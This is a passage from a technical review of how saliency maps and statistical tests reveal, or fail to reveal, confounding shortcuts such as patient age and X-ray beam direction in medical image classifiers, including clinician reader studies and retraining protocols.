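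Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted training pixels matter. Using small photographs, they kept only the 10% of a training image's pixels that were most strongly highlighted, replaced the rest with average values and trained the network for one more step. The error on the related test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels. The advantage over random pixels was clear until they kept about 70% of the pixels. This supports the maps' faithfulness, but the test was not specific to shortcuts.

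In another experiment, they added a patch to between 0 and 100% of the training pictures of dogs, and then to test pictures of ships. As the proportion of patched dog pictures rose, the networks mistook more patched ships for dogs, and more of the brightest pixels in the maps of the most harmful training images fell on the patch. Some of the increase in bright pixels on the patch may be automatic, since more of the dog pictures contained a patch to highlight. The method also requires access to the training images, and a diffuse signal such as blur could be as hard to recognise in them as in a test image.

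Other recent work combines maps from many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises the attribution for each part of a picture, and detects shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of images or in different positions. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for signals that people can't see. They divide images into regions, rank the regions by attribution in each image and take each region's median rank across a dataset.

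One method ranks image regions by saliency for three networks: the one under examination, one trained for the same task on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict the attribute itself. If the examined network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's does, the examined network may be using signs of sex. The balanced network serves as a control, because regions that stand out in any map should rank highly for it too. In tests on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations between rankings varied with how strongly the attribute and the label were associated in the training data. Researchers can use this method without knowing what the signs of sex look like or where they are, but they must already suspect that sex is a confounder and have it recorded for the training images.

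## What people conclude from maps of confounded models

People can miss a shortcut even when a saliency map contains evidence of it, because they have to notice the evidence and draw the right conclusion. When a developer or doctor trusts a confounded model after looking at its maps, there are three possible explanations. The evidence may be missing from the map, for instance because the image has no tag. The evidence may be on the map, but the reader doesn't recognise it as a sign of trouble. Or the map may highlight a region that makes medical sense, which reassures the reader.

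A saliency map could easily reassure a reader even when the network relies on a shortcut. Achara and colleagues list chest drains among the known shortcuts in X-rays. Doctors use a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. A map that highlights the drain marks the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so a radiologist may well accept it.

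### Warned and unwarned users of a dog-breed classifier

Besides measuring the maps of networks with planted signals, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning.

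Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influence-function rankings. TCAV measures how strongly the score for a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as images with hospital tags. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
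|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who used TCAV and had been warned about the confounding signal rejected the model that relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods works for people who don't already suspect the signal. TCAV's success fits this conclusion, because the method directly tests a concept that someone has to think of first.

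The ratings are slightly more favourable to the maps than this conclusion suggests. Without a warning, people gave the reliant model a 4 when they saw only predictions and a 3 when they saw any of the explanations, and these differences were statistically significant. SmoothGrad users still gave the normal model a 4, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt about the reliant model specifically. People who saw influence functions gave both models a 3, which suggests that these explanations made them more cautious about either model. But a neutral rating would probably not stop a hospital or company from using a model, and among warned users SmoothGrad had no significant effect on the reliant model's rating.

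Warned SmoothGrad users did not reject a model that relied on a visible tag. The cause is more likely to be false alarms than a failure to highlight the tag. On tagged dog photographs, SmoothGrad maps resembled the ideal map almost as closely for normal networks (0.73) as for those that relied on the tag (0.76), so a user who looked for the tag would have found it highlighted in both cases.

### Clinicians assisted by deliberately biased models

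In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, December 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to receive AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 to receive predictions alone.

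Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Two cases came without AI help and six came with it. The trial's registration, in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, explains that the model was a standard one in three of the six cases and a biased one in the other three. Each clinician encountered one of three biases:

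- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model, and the clinicians did not know which kind of model they were seeing. Clinicians in the heatmap group saw a Grad-CAM map for any diagnosis that scored above 50 out of 100.

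The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI help. The table shows their accuracy with AI help, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, but this difference was not statistically significant. Heatmaps may still have a small benefit, but clinicians who saw them remained about nine points less accurate than they had been without any AI. Accuracy was measured across three diagnoses per case, and the models were biased on only one. If clinicians judged the other two as well as before, the biased models lowered their accuracy on the third by about 34 points.

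At least some of the maps for the age-biased model showed signs of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because the researchers had trained the model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To recognise the fault, they had to realise that bones are of little use in diagnosing pneumonia, and to identify age as the cue, they also had to know that bone density falls with age. They had only three biased cases in which to notice a pattern, and two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI can be systematically biased by patient demographics. An ordinary confounded model could be harder to recognise, since it may use signs of both age and pneumonia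 and produce a map that covers both bones and lungs.

The signal may have been less visible for the other two biases. The filter altered the whole X-ray, and a map of a network that responds to such a change can highlight the lungs, as in the earlier example of a network that measures contrast. The published averages combine all three biases, so a missing signal could explain part of the result.

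These figures offer little evidence that the heatmaps falsely reassured clinicians. If the heatmaps had mainly made the biased predictions more convincing, accuracy should have been lower with them than without them, but it was slightly higher. Some clinicians may have found the maps reassuring while others found them suspicious, which an average would not show.

### Wrong advice in later reader studies

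Much of the later research tests whether explanations protect readers from wrong advice in general, without training a model on confounded data. Wrong advice is hard to resist even without a saliency map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists invented AI suggestions for mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. According to the review, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

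Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Of the two that found a benefit, one presented similar cases and the other presented evidence for and against the diagnosis; neither used a standard heatmap. Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, so these counts are better evidence of what researchers have measured than of how well each method works.

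The review also discusses an experiment with 92 radiologists, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method cannot explain the result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians spent no more time looking at saliency maps when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for COVID-19 X-rays during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. Physicians who ignore a model avoid errors from its confounding but also get no benefit from its maps.

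A study of mammograms by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had a much better result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes how six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale used to grade suspicion of cancer. When the advice came before the radiologists' own reading, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without maps and 17.8% with them. When it came afterwards, they wrongly revised their first judgement in 33.9% of the altered cases without maps and 17.2% with them.

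The round with maps came last, so the radiologists may have improved partly because they had already worked with the AI. The study is also weaker evidence about confounding than about wrong advice, because the researchers altered the recommendations and not the model. If the maps still reflected the model's original output, they could contradict an altered recommendation and reveal that it was wrong. A confounded model produces its map and its advice from the same computation, so a radiologist would find no such contradiction.

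Other experiments suggest that readers judge advice partly by whether the highlighted region looks right. A 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a comparison of local explanations, which highlight parts of the image, with global ones, which show similar images from other cases. When the AI was right, doctors' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Doctors given local explanations tended to trust the AI sooner, whether or not it was right. However, the difference for wrong advice is small, and without a group that saw no explanation, these figures cannot show whether highlighting made wrong advice more harmful.

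*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. The model correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of eight radiologists thought its heatmap highlighted the wrong region. All eight had first judged the lesion benign, and seven kept that diagnosis. The researchers chose this case to illustrate an error, and the radiologists might have kept their diagnosis without a heatmap too. But if radiologists reject a model's advice when the highlighted region looks wrong, they could catch a model that relies on collarbones but would probably miss one that relies on a chest drain.

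Explanations can also affect whether people buy or adopt a system. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists used a simulated AI system to assess how far lung cancers had spread. Each of three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, made them more willing to adopt the system than they were without explanations. They considered the explanations useful for challenging the AI's recommendations, but their willingness to adopt a system is not evidence that they could recognise a confounded one.

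### Designs that separate the three explanations

An experiment that only compares accuracy with and without maps may show that the maps failed, but usually not why. The table lists three comparisons that would help find the reason, each using a model already confirmed to rely on a shortcut. The entries show the results to expect if only one explanation applies.

| Comparison | Signal missing from the map | Signal not recognised | Plausible region reassures the reader |
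|---|---|---|---|
| Real map against no map | No difference | No difference | Readers accept more wrong advice with the map |
| Ideal map, marking only the shortcut, against real map | Readers detect the shortcut more often | Little difference | Readers improve only if the shortcut lies in an implausible place |
| Warning that names the shortcut against no warning, both with the real map | The map adds nothing to the warning | Readers detect the shortcut more often | Readers may improve if the warning makes them doubt the region |

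The last comparison also needs a group that is warned but sees no maps, because a reader told about lead markers might distrust the model even without a map. Adebayo and colleagues included such a group. The content of the warning matters too. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023) divided radiologists into four groups, which saw a video about the potential of medical AI, one about its pitfalls, one about both, or no video. This design can test whether general scepticism helps, but a radiologist who has heard that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know which region to distrust.

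Researchers can test whether people overlook a model's mistakes because the explanation lacks information by giving them an explanation known to be complete. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants saw the coefficients of linear models that predicted house prices. The coefficients describe these models exactly, yet participants found it hard to detect their mistakes.

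The opposite control is a map with no information about the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used such maps in a set of experiments, including one with a classifier trained on biased pictures of huskies and wolves. Participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images. Some saw an explanation, some saw none, and some saw a map of what stands out visually, calculated without using the classifier. These uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions. This control is particularly relevant because attribution maps can also partly reflect visual prominence, as the watermark experiments on cats and dogs suggested.

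Reader studies often vary only whether the AI's advice is right, although its saliency map can be wrong independently of the advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) allows for errors in both the predictions and the explanations, and compares saliency maps, written explanations and the two combined. With enough cases of each kind, this design can show whether readers respond to the quality of an explanation or only to its presence.

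Another approach is to test the maps without human readers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests whether the maps can indicate when a classifier is wrong. If maps fail such a test, training readers is unlikely to help. Even maps that pass may not be usable by people, because a computer can detect differences between maps that a person cannot see, as it did in the experiments with Explainer Divergence Scores.

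When the signal is visible but readers miss it, researchers can study what happened by tracking the readers' eyes and asking for their reasons. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings. In a repeat of the pneumonia experiment, eye-tracking would show whether clinicians had looked at the highlighted collarbones, and their written reasons would help show whether they had understood why those bones mattered.

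## How to test an explanation for confounding

Among clinicians using a biased model, those who saw heatmaps made nearly as many errors as those who did not. Developers therefore need tests that do not depend on someone noticing a suspicious region. These tests use information that a heatmap of a single image lacks, such as patients' recorded ages, edited images, or other models trained for comparison.

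### Predicting the confounder from the score

The cheapest test needs only a model's scores and a record of the suspected confounder. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, applied it to a network that detects pneumonia. They suspected that the network used the direction of the X-ray beam, which enters through the front of the chest when staff bring a portable machine to the bedside. The test has three steps:

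1. Run the diagnosis model on a set of images and keep only the score for each image.
2. Train a small second network to predict the confounder from that single number.
3. Measure the second network's AUROC on new images. A value near 0.5 means that the score holds no usable information about the confounder.

Networks that received the whole image identified both the beam direction and the patient's sex almost perfectly. The second network, given only the pneumonia score, could still predict beam direction but not sex. In the training data, 3.9% of images with the beam from the back showed pneumonia, compared with 2.1% of those with the beam from the front. The rate was 2.4% in both men and women, so sex did not help the pneumonia network predict pneumonia, even though it could be identified from the images.

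Janizek and colleagues then built four training sets of 20,000 images, varying how much more common pneumonia was with one beam direction than with the other. When the rates differ, even a perfect diagnosis would carry some information about direction. If the rates are $p_1$ and $p_0$, a score of 1 for every image with pneumonia and 0 for every other image predicts direction with an AUROC of $0.5 + (p_1 - p_0)/2$. The third column of the table gives this value for comparison.

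| Ratio of pneumonia rates | Direction predicted from the score (AUROC) | Same, for a perfect diagnosis | Pneumonia AUROC at another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The scores differed by beam direction far more than the disease could explain, and the networks did worse at another hospital as the imbalance grew. Bedside patients may have other lung problems that resemble pneumonia, which could make scores differ by direction without any shortcut. The first row makes that unlikely here, because the difference disappeared when the training set was balanced.

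Janizek and colleagues concluded that attribution maps can raise a suspicion of confounding but can hardly rule it out. For a network trained to recognise beam direction, expected gradients highlighted the side markers and printed text, but also pixels throughout the image, including the lungs. A pneumonia network could therefore rely on beam direction even if its map concentrated on the lungs. The researchers also trained a pneumonia network adversarially, so that beam direction could no longer be predicted from its score. Its AUROC at the other hospital was 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary network. Its maps seemed to concentrate more on the lungs, but the researchers could not tell from them how much beam direction had influenced either network.

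Age needs a stricter version of the test when patients are much older than controls, because any accurate diagnosis will then predict age. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposes the partial confounder test. Its null hypothesis is that the prediction $\hat{y}$ is independent of the confounder $c$ among people with the same true label $y$:

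$$\hat{y} \perp c \mid y$$

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, one can test whether the scores vary with age beyond what the diagnosis explains by shuffling the ages among the patients and, separately, among the controls. The scores do vary in this way if they correlate more strongly with the real ages than with nearly all the shuffled ones. In models of brain connectivity in 1,865 people, this test revealed confounders that nobody had reported and showed that common corrections sometimes fail.

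The full test has the opposite null hypothesis to the partial test, that the confounder alone drives the predictions. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a 2026 study of UK Biobank data, uses both tests. A p-value below 0.05 is evidence of confounding in the partial test, but in the full test it is evidence that the confounder alone doesn't drive the predictions. A larger p-value doesn't prove the null hypothesis in either test, especially in a small sample.

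The invented example of cortex and ventricles shows what the score test adds to a map. The next table gives the correlation between score and age among controls for the same four models.

| Training data | Regions on the map | Correlation of score and age |
|---|---|---|
| Age spares the cortex; patients older | Cortex and ventricles | 0.60 |
| Age spares the cortex; ages matched | Cortex | 0 |
| Age thins the cortex; patients older | Cortex | 0.71 |
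| Age thins the cortex; ages matched | Cortex and ventricles | 0.18 |

The third model has the most reassuring map, but its score is the most strongly tied to age. In the fourth model, the ventricles look suspicious, but they act as a suppressor and the score varies little with age. The test therefore measures how much age affects the score overall, and can miss a model that uses signs of age as a correction. It can also flag a sound model. If a disease and normal ageing both widen the ventricles, a model that measures them will give older controls higher scores even if its training groups were matched for age.

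### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

A developer who finds that scores vary with age may want to know whether this makes the model less reliable for some patients. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, answer this by deliberately changing how much a network knows about age:

1. Add a second output to the diagnosis network that predicts age from the same internal features.
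2. Train many copies. In some, let the age output adjust the shared features so that they encode age more strongly, and in others reverse its training signal so that they encode age less.
3. Freeze each copy's features, train a new age predictor on them, and record its average error in years. A larger error means weaker encoding.
4. Measure how the rates of correctly detected cases and false alarms change with the patient's age.
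5. Check across the copies whether weaker encoding goes with more equal error rates.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 copies of a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They repeated this with two altered versions of the training set, one with a larger age difference between positive and negative cases and one with almost none. A negative correlation in the table means that copies with less information about age treated patients of different ages more equally.

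| Training data | Age difference | Correlation of age-prediction error with inequality | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About 0 years | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |

The test responded as it should to a shortcut of known strength. Ordinary performance figures would have been misleading, because the average AUROC was highest with the biased data (0.90, compared with 0.88 for the other two).

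The experiment also shows that finding age in a network's features isn't enough to establish how much the network relies on it. Brown and colleagues compared copies of the network that contained about the same amount of information about age, enough to predict it to within about nine years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in copies trained on balanced data, and by 47% in copies trained on biased data.

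This limits what newer auditing software can establish. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods for detecting information about sex, age and race in networks' internal features. Three gave false alarms every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Of the other ten, three or four detected age in features from one collection of chest X-rays, and two did so in another. Cajas and colleagues recommend relying on agreement between methods, which reduces false alarms. But even full agreement would show only that the features contain information about age.

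Shortcut testing can also suggest that the obvious shortcut does not explain a model's errors. In a skin-disease model, people with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the features encoded age strongly, and the model missed more acne in older patients. Yet the correlation in step 5 was not significant (−0.18, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne that looks different in older people, or labels of uneven quality. This negative result is tentative, since the correlation is almost as large as the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays. The p-value also depends on how many copies of the model the researchers chose to train, so it is a poor measure of the size of the problem.

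Gichoya and colleagues suspected that diagnostic networks use race but lacked evidence, which this test supplies. Among copies of a network that detects an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more strongly had more unequal error rates for Black and White patients (correlation 0.47, p < 0.001). Some copies were fairer than the original network and just as accurate.

The test requires the training data, recorded ages and enough computing power to train dozens of networks. Its result applies to a way of training rather than to one finished model, and it is unreliable if the copies don't vary widely in how much they encode age. Because step 4 fits a curve that only rises or only falls, the test would miss a model that does badly on both the youngest and the oldest patients.

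### Generating images in which one attribute changes

Neither test identifies what in the image carries the information about age. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, look for it with StylEx, a method that generates altered versions of an image:

1. Train a network with one output for the diagnosis and others for suspected confounders, in this case sex and whether the person is over 60.
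2. Train a generator to rebuild images from several thousand adjustable attributes, with a penalty if the network's outputs for the rebuilt image differ from those for the original.
3. Increase and decrease one attribute at a time, and keep those that most affect the diagnosis output.
4. Record how each of these attributes affects the age and sex outputs.
5. Show the altered images to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists, who describe what has changed and suggest why it matters.

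One network used photographs of the outer eye to predict whether a person had a low level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Thicker, darker eyeliner raised both the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and the predicted probability that the person was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel concluded that the network had probably learned a confounder. If a saliency map had highlighted the eyelid, a doctor might have thought the network was detecting pale skin.

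Another network predicted poor control of blood sugar. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris that is common in older people, raised the predicted age but lowered the predicted probability of poor control. This surprised the panel, because average blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme for people with diabetes, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The older people who remained were therefore healthier than expected, which reversed the usual relation between age and disease. Plots of the data supported this explanation.

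The extra outputs help test whether a confounder explains a prediction. A network that separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays gave darker images a higher probability of being abnormal, and the panel suspected that many of the darker images came from portable machines. That network had no output for beam direction or any other confounder, so the panel's suggestion remained a guess.

If an attribute changes both outputs, the diagnosis depends on something that the network also associates with the confounder, but that association isn't necessarily spurious. For example, if a network has correctly learned that a disease widens the ventricles, wider ventricles could raise both the predicted age and the predicted probability of the disease.

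The generator is another source of error, because Lang and colleagues trained it on the same images as the network under test. If nearly everyone with heavy eyeliner in those photographs is a woman, an attribute that looks like eyeliner may also subtly change the lashes or skin, and the network may be responding to those changes. Training the generator on data without the correlation would help, as would drawing eyeliner on real photographs by hand. The method also needs tens of thousands of images, so it would be hard to use in a brain study with a few hundred participants. The experts could see the effects of some attributes but could not explain them.

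Covering the suspected feature is an easier way to edit an image, but it can mislead. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain scan that a network correctly classified as containing a tumour. When they blacked out parts of the scan that did not matter to the diagnosis, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They reduce this bias by fitting a small correction to the network's outputs on masked images. Anyone who covers a lead marker or a ventricle should at least also cover random areas of the same size and compare the changes in output.

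### Retraining and comparing the maps

Developers who can train new models can test directly whether an imbalance in the data affected a map:

1. Train several networks on the original data that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images.
2. Train the same number on balanced data, or on the original images with the suspected signal removed.
3. Make maps of the same test images with all the networks.
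4. Compare the difference between the two groups with the differences inside each group.

The fourth step is easy to skip. Janizek and colleagues saw clear differences between the maps of their ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but two networks trained with different seeds can also produce different maps.

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart using X-rays from two hospital collections. In an unbalanced training set, 90% of the positive images came from the first collection, and the test set reversed this relation. In a balanced training set, both collections supplied equal numbers of positive images. Over ten seeds each, the average AUROC was 0.70 with the unbalanced training set and 0.93 with the balanced one.

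The researchers scored the maps by their overlap with a circle that excluded the image edges, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. For gradient maps, the average score was 0.40 with the hospital imbalance and 0.48 without it. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.03 in both groups, so two networks from the same group would typically differ by about 0.04. A difference of 0.08 between averages of ten networks is therefore unlikely to be due to the seeds, but the same difference between two single networks would be weak evidence of an effect. Occlusion maps gave almost the same result (0.41 and 0.49). Part of the difference might come from the test images, because the proportion of positive test images from each hospital also differed between the two versions.

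Balancing the data can leave fewer images for training. Janizek and colleagues had to discard 77,117 images, 35% of the training data, to equalise the pneumonia rates for the two beam directions. The AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68 at the original hospital and from 0.70 to 0.69 at the other one. The saliency maps of a network trained on the balanced data might change because it has learned less about pneumonia. Training a third group of networks on a random subset of the same size that keeps the imbalance would separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having fewer images.

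If the balanced networks' maps differ from those of this third group by more than maps vary between seeds, the imbalance affected what the networks learned. The direction of the change is harder to interpret, because in the invented example matching made the ventricles appear on the map in one case and disappear in another. Comparing averages may also miss subtle differences. A classifier like the one used in Explainer Divergence Scores could detect them, but it would also detect harmless side effects of retraining.

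### Good maps from poor models

It is tempting to skip these tests and train a model until its maps highlight the right region. Viviano and colleagues expected this to work. They tried five ways of making networks ignore everything outside a mask:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image.
- ActDiff penalises any difference between the network's features for the full image and for the shuffled copy.
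- Adversarial training uses a second network that tries to tell those two sets of features apart.
- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalise gradients outside the mask, and so act on the saliency map itself.

The first experiment used artificial images containing one or two crosses and a small box whose position indicated the correct answer during training. In the test images, the position indicated the opposite answer, and ordinary networks got every image wrong. In this experiment, networks with better saliency maps also did better on the test.

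This relation did not hold with real X-rays. The table gives averages over ten seeds for the enlarged-heart task and for a pneumonia task in which 90% of the positive training images had one beam direction and 90% of the positive test images had the other. In the pneumonia task, the masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: map overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: map overlap |
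|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the pneumonia task, GradMask produced the best maps, but its network performed no better than chance. ActDiff raised the AUROC from far below chance to 0.68, while its maps became slightly worse. For an enlarged heart, masked training gave the highest AUROC, but its maps were no better than those of an ordinary network. When the training data contained no imbalance, some of the methods reduced performance. ActDiff, for example, lowered the AUROC for an enlarged heart from 0.93 to 0.63.

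One likely reason is that a mask cannot exclude a confounder that also affects the region inside it. Beam direction, for example, changes how the lungs themselves look. Viviano and colleagues used small datasets with extreme imbalances, and they caution that the relation might be stronger with other data. Maps may still contain some information about confounding, but a developer can't conclude that a model is free of it because the map highlights the right region.

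### Searching a model's internal features

Most of these tests start with a confounder that someone has thought of and recorded, but some recent methods look for candidates inside the model. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, study vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. They train a second, simpler model to reproduce part of the transformer's internal calculation using only a few active features at a time. People can often recognise what a feature represents, such as "wheels" or "graffiti", from the images that activate it most.

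For each class, the method then compares how strongly a feature feeds into the class, according to the weights, with how often the feature is active in a broad collection of pictures of that class. It flags a feature as a suspected shortcut if the connection is strong but the feature is rarely present. The method identified graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found with the help of human inspection. In a separate test on birds, Chen and colleagues switched off features that appeared to represent the background. Accuracy for water birds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%.

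Two examples cannot show how many shortcuts the search misses, and it would be especially likely to miss age. Signs of an old brain are common among patients with many diseases, so a feature that detects them would be strongly connected and frequently active, a combination that the method labels "causal". To recognise the feature as a shortcut, researchers would need scans in which patients are no older than other people.

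*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that erases combinations of concepts from a network's internal features. The user lists the concepts in words, and the method looks for the smallest sets that are enough to preserve a prediction and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. One picture of a ship kept its label as long as the concept "harbour" remained. Erasing several concepts together could help when a network has the same information from several sources, because tests that cover one region at a time fail in that case. But the user has to be able to name the concept, which is harder for the signature of a scanner than for a harbour. Erasing one concept can also weaken others.

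### A protocol for patients who are older than controls

Suppose that developers have brain scans of 500 patients with an average age of 70 and 500 controls with an average age of 60, with a standard deviation of ten years in both groups. They train a network on 400 people from each group and keep the rest for testing. The network reaches an AUROC of 0.85, and its map highlights the ventricles. The developers have chosen an attribution method that passes the randomization tests. They could then proceed as follows:

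1. Predict the diagnosis from age alone. If ages are normally distributed, this gives an AUROC of about 0.76. No model that detects only signs of age can do better on average, so a network that clearly exceeds this value cannot be relying on age alone. Age could still account for much of its performance.
2. Correlate the score with age, separately among the 100 test controls and the 100 test patients. The margin of error is about 0.2 in each group. A correlation clearly different from zero rules out a score that is independent of age once the diagnosis is known. If the correlation and its margin are both small, the result rules out a strong steady effect of age on the score.
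3. Form a matched subset of the test group, which would contain about 60 patients and 60 controls. An AUROC near 0.5 rules out the claim that the network is good at recognising the disease among people of the same age. An AUROC well above 0.5 rules out age as the only explanation for its success. The margin of error is about 0.09, so a moderate fall from 0.85 may not be detectable.
4. Edit test scans so that only the width of the ventricles changes, and record the diagnosis output along with the output of a separate network that estimates age. If the diagnosis output doesn't move, the developers can reject the idea that the network measures ventricular width, and should suspect the map or look for another property of that region. If it moves much more than after similar edits elsewhere, they can reject the idea that the ventricles stand out on the map only because of their sharp edges.
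5. Train ten networks on an age-matched part of the training data and ten on random subsets of the same size that keep the age difference. If the ventricles fade from the maps of the matched networks by more than the seeds can explain, neither chance nor the smaller sample is a sufficient explanation. If the maps agree closely, the developers can rule out a large effect of the age difference on them.
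6. Measure the ventricles directly and compare patients with controls of the same calendar age. If the volumes are nearly equal, the developers can reject the conclusion that the disease substantially widens the ventricles in these patients. If the patients' ventricles are larger, the age difference between the groups cannot be the whole reason for the association. The disease might widen the ventricles directly or speed up ageing, and this comparison can't distinguish the two.

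A network can be confounded even when the region its map highlights is associated with the disease. For example, the score might correlate with age at 0.5 among controls and the AUROC might fall to 0.65 in the matched subset, in which case the network would be confounded by age. Patients might still have larger ventricles than controls of the same age, so the disease would also be associated with larger ventricles. If patients and controls of the same age had equal ventricle volumes instead, the map would have led the developers to the wrong region for studying the disease, even if it correctly described the network.

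If the developers intend to use the network in a clinic, they could add shortcut testing after the fifth step to see whether errors become more equal when the network encodes age less strongly. They should also repeat the second and third steps for hospital, scanner and any other recorded variable, because matching on age and sex alone would not have exposed the confounding in the New York hip-fracture network.
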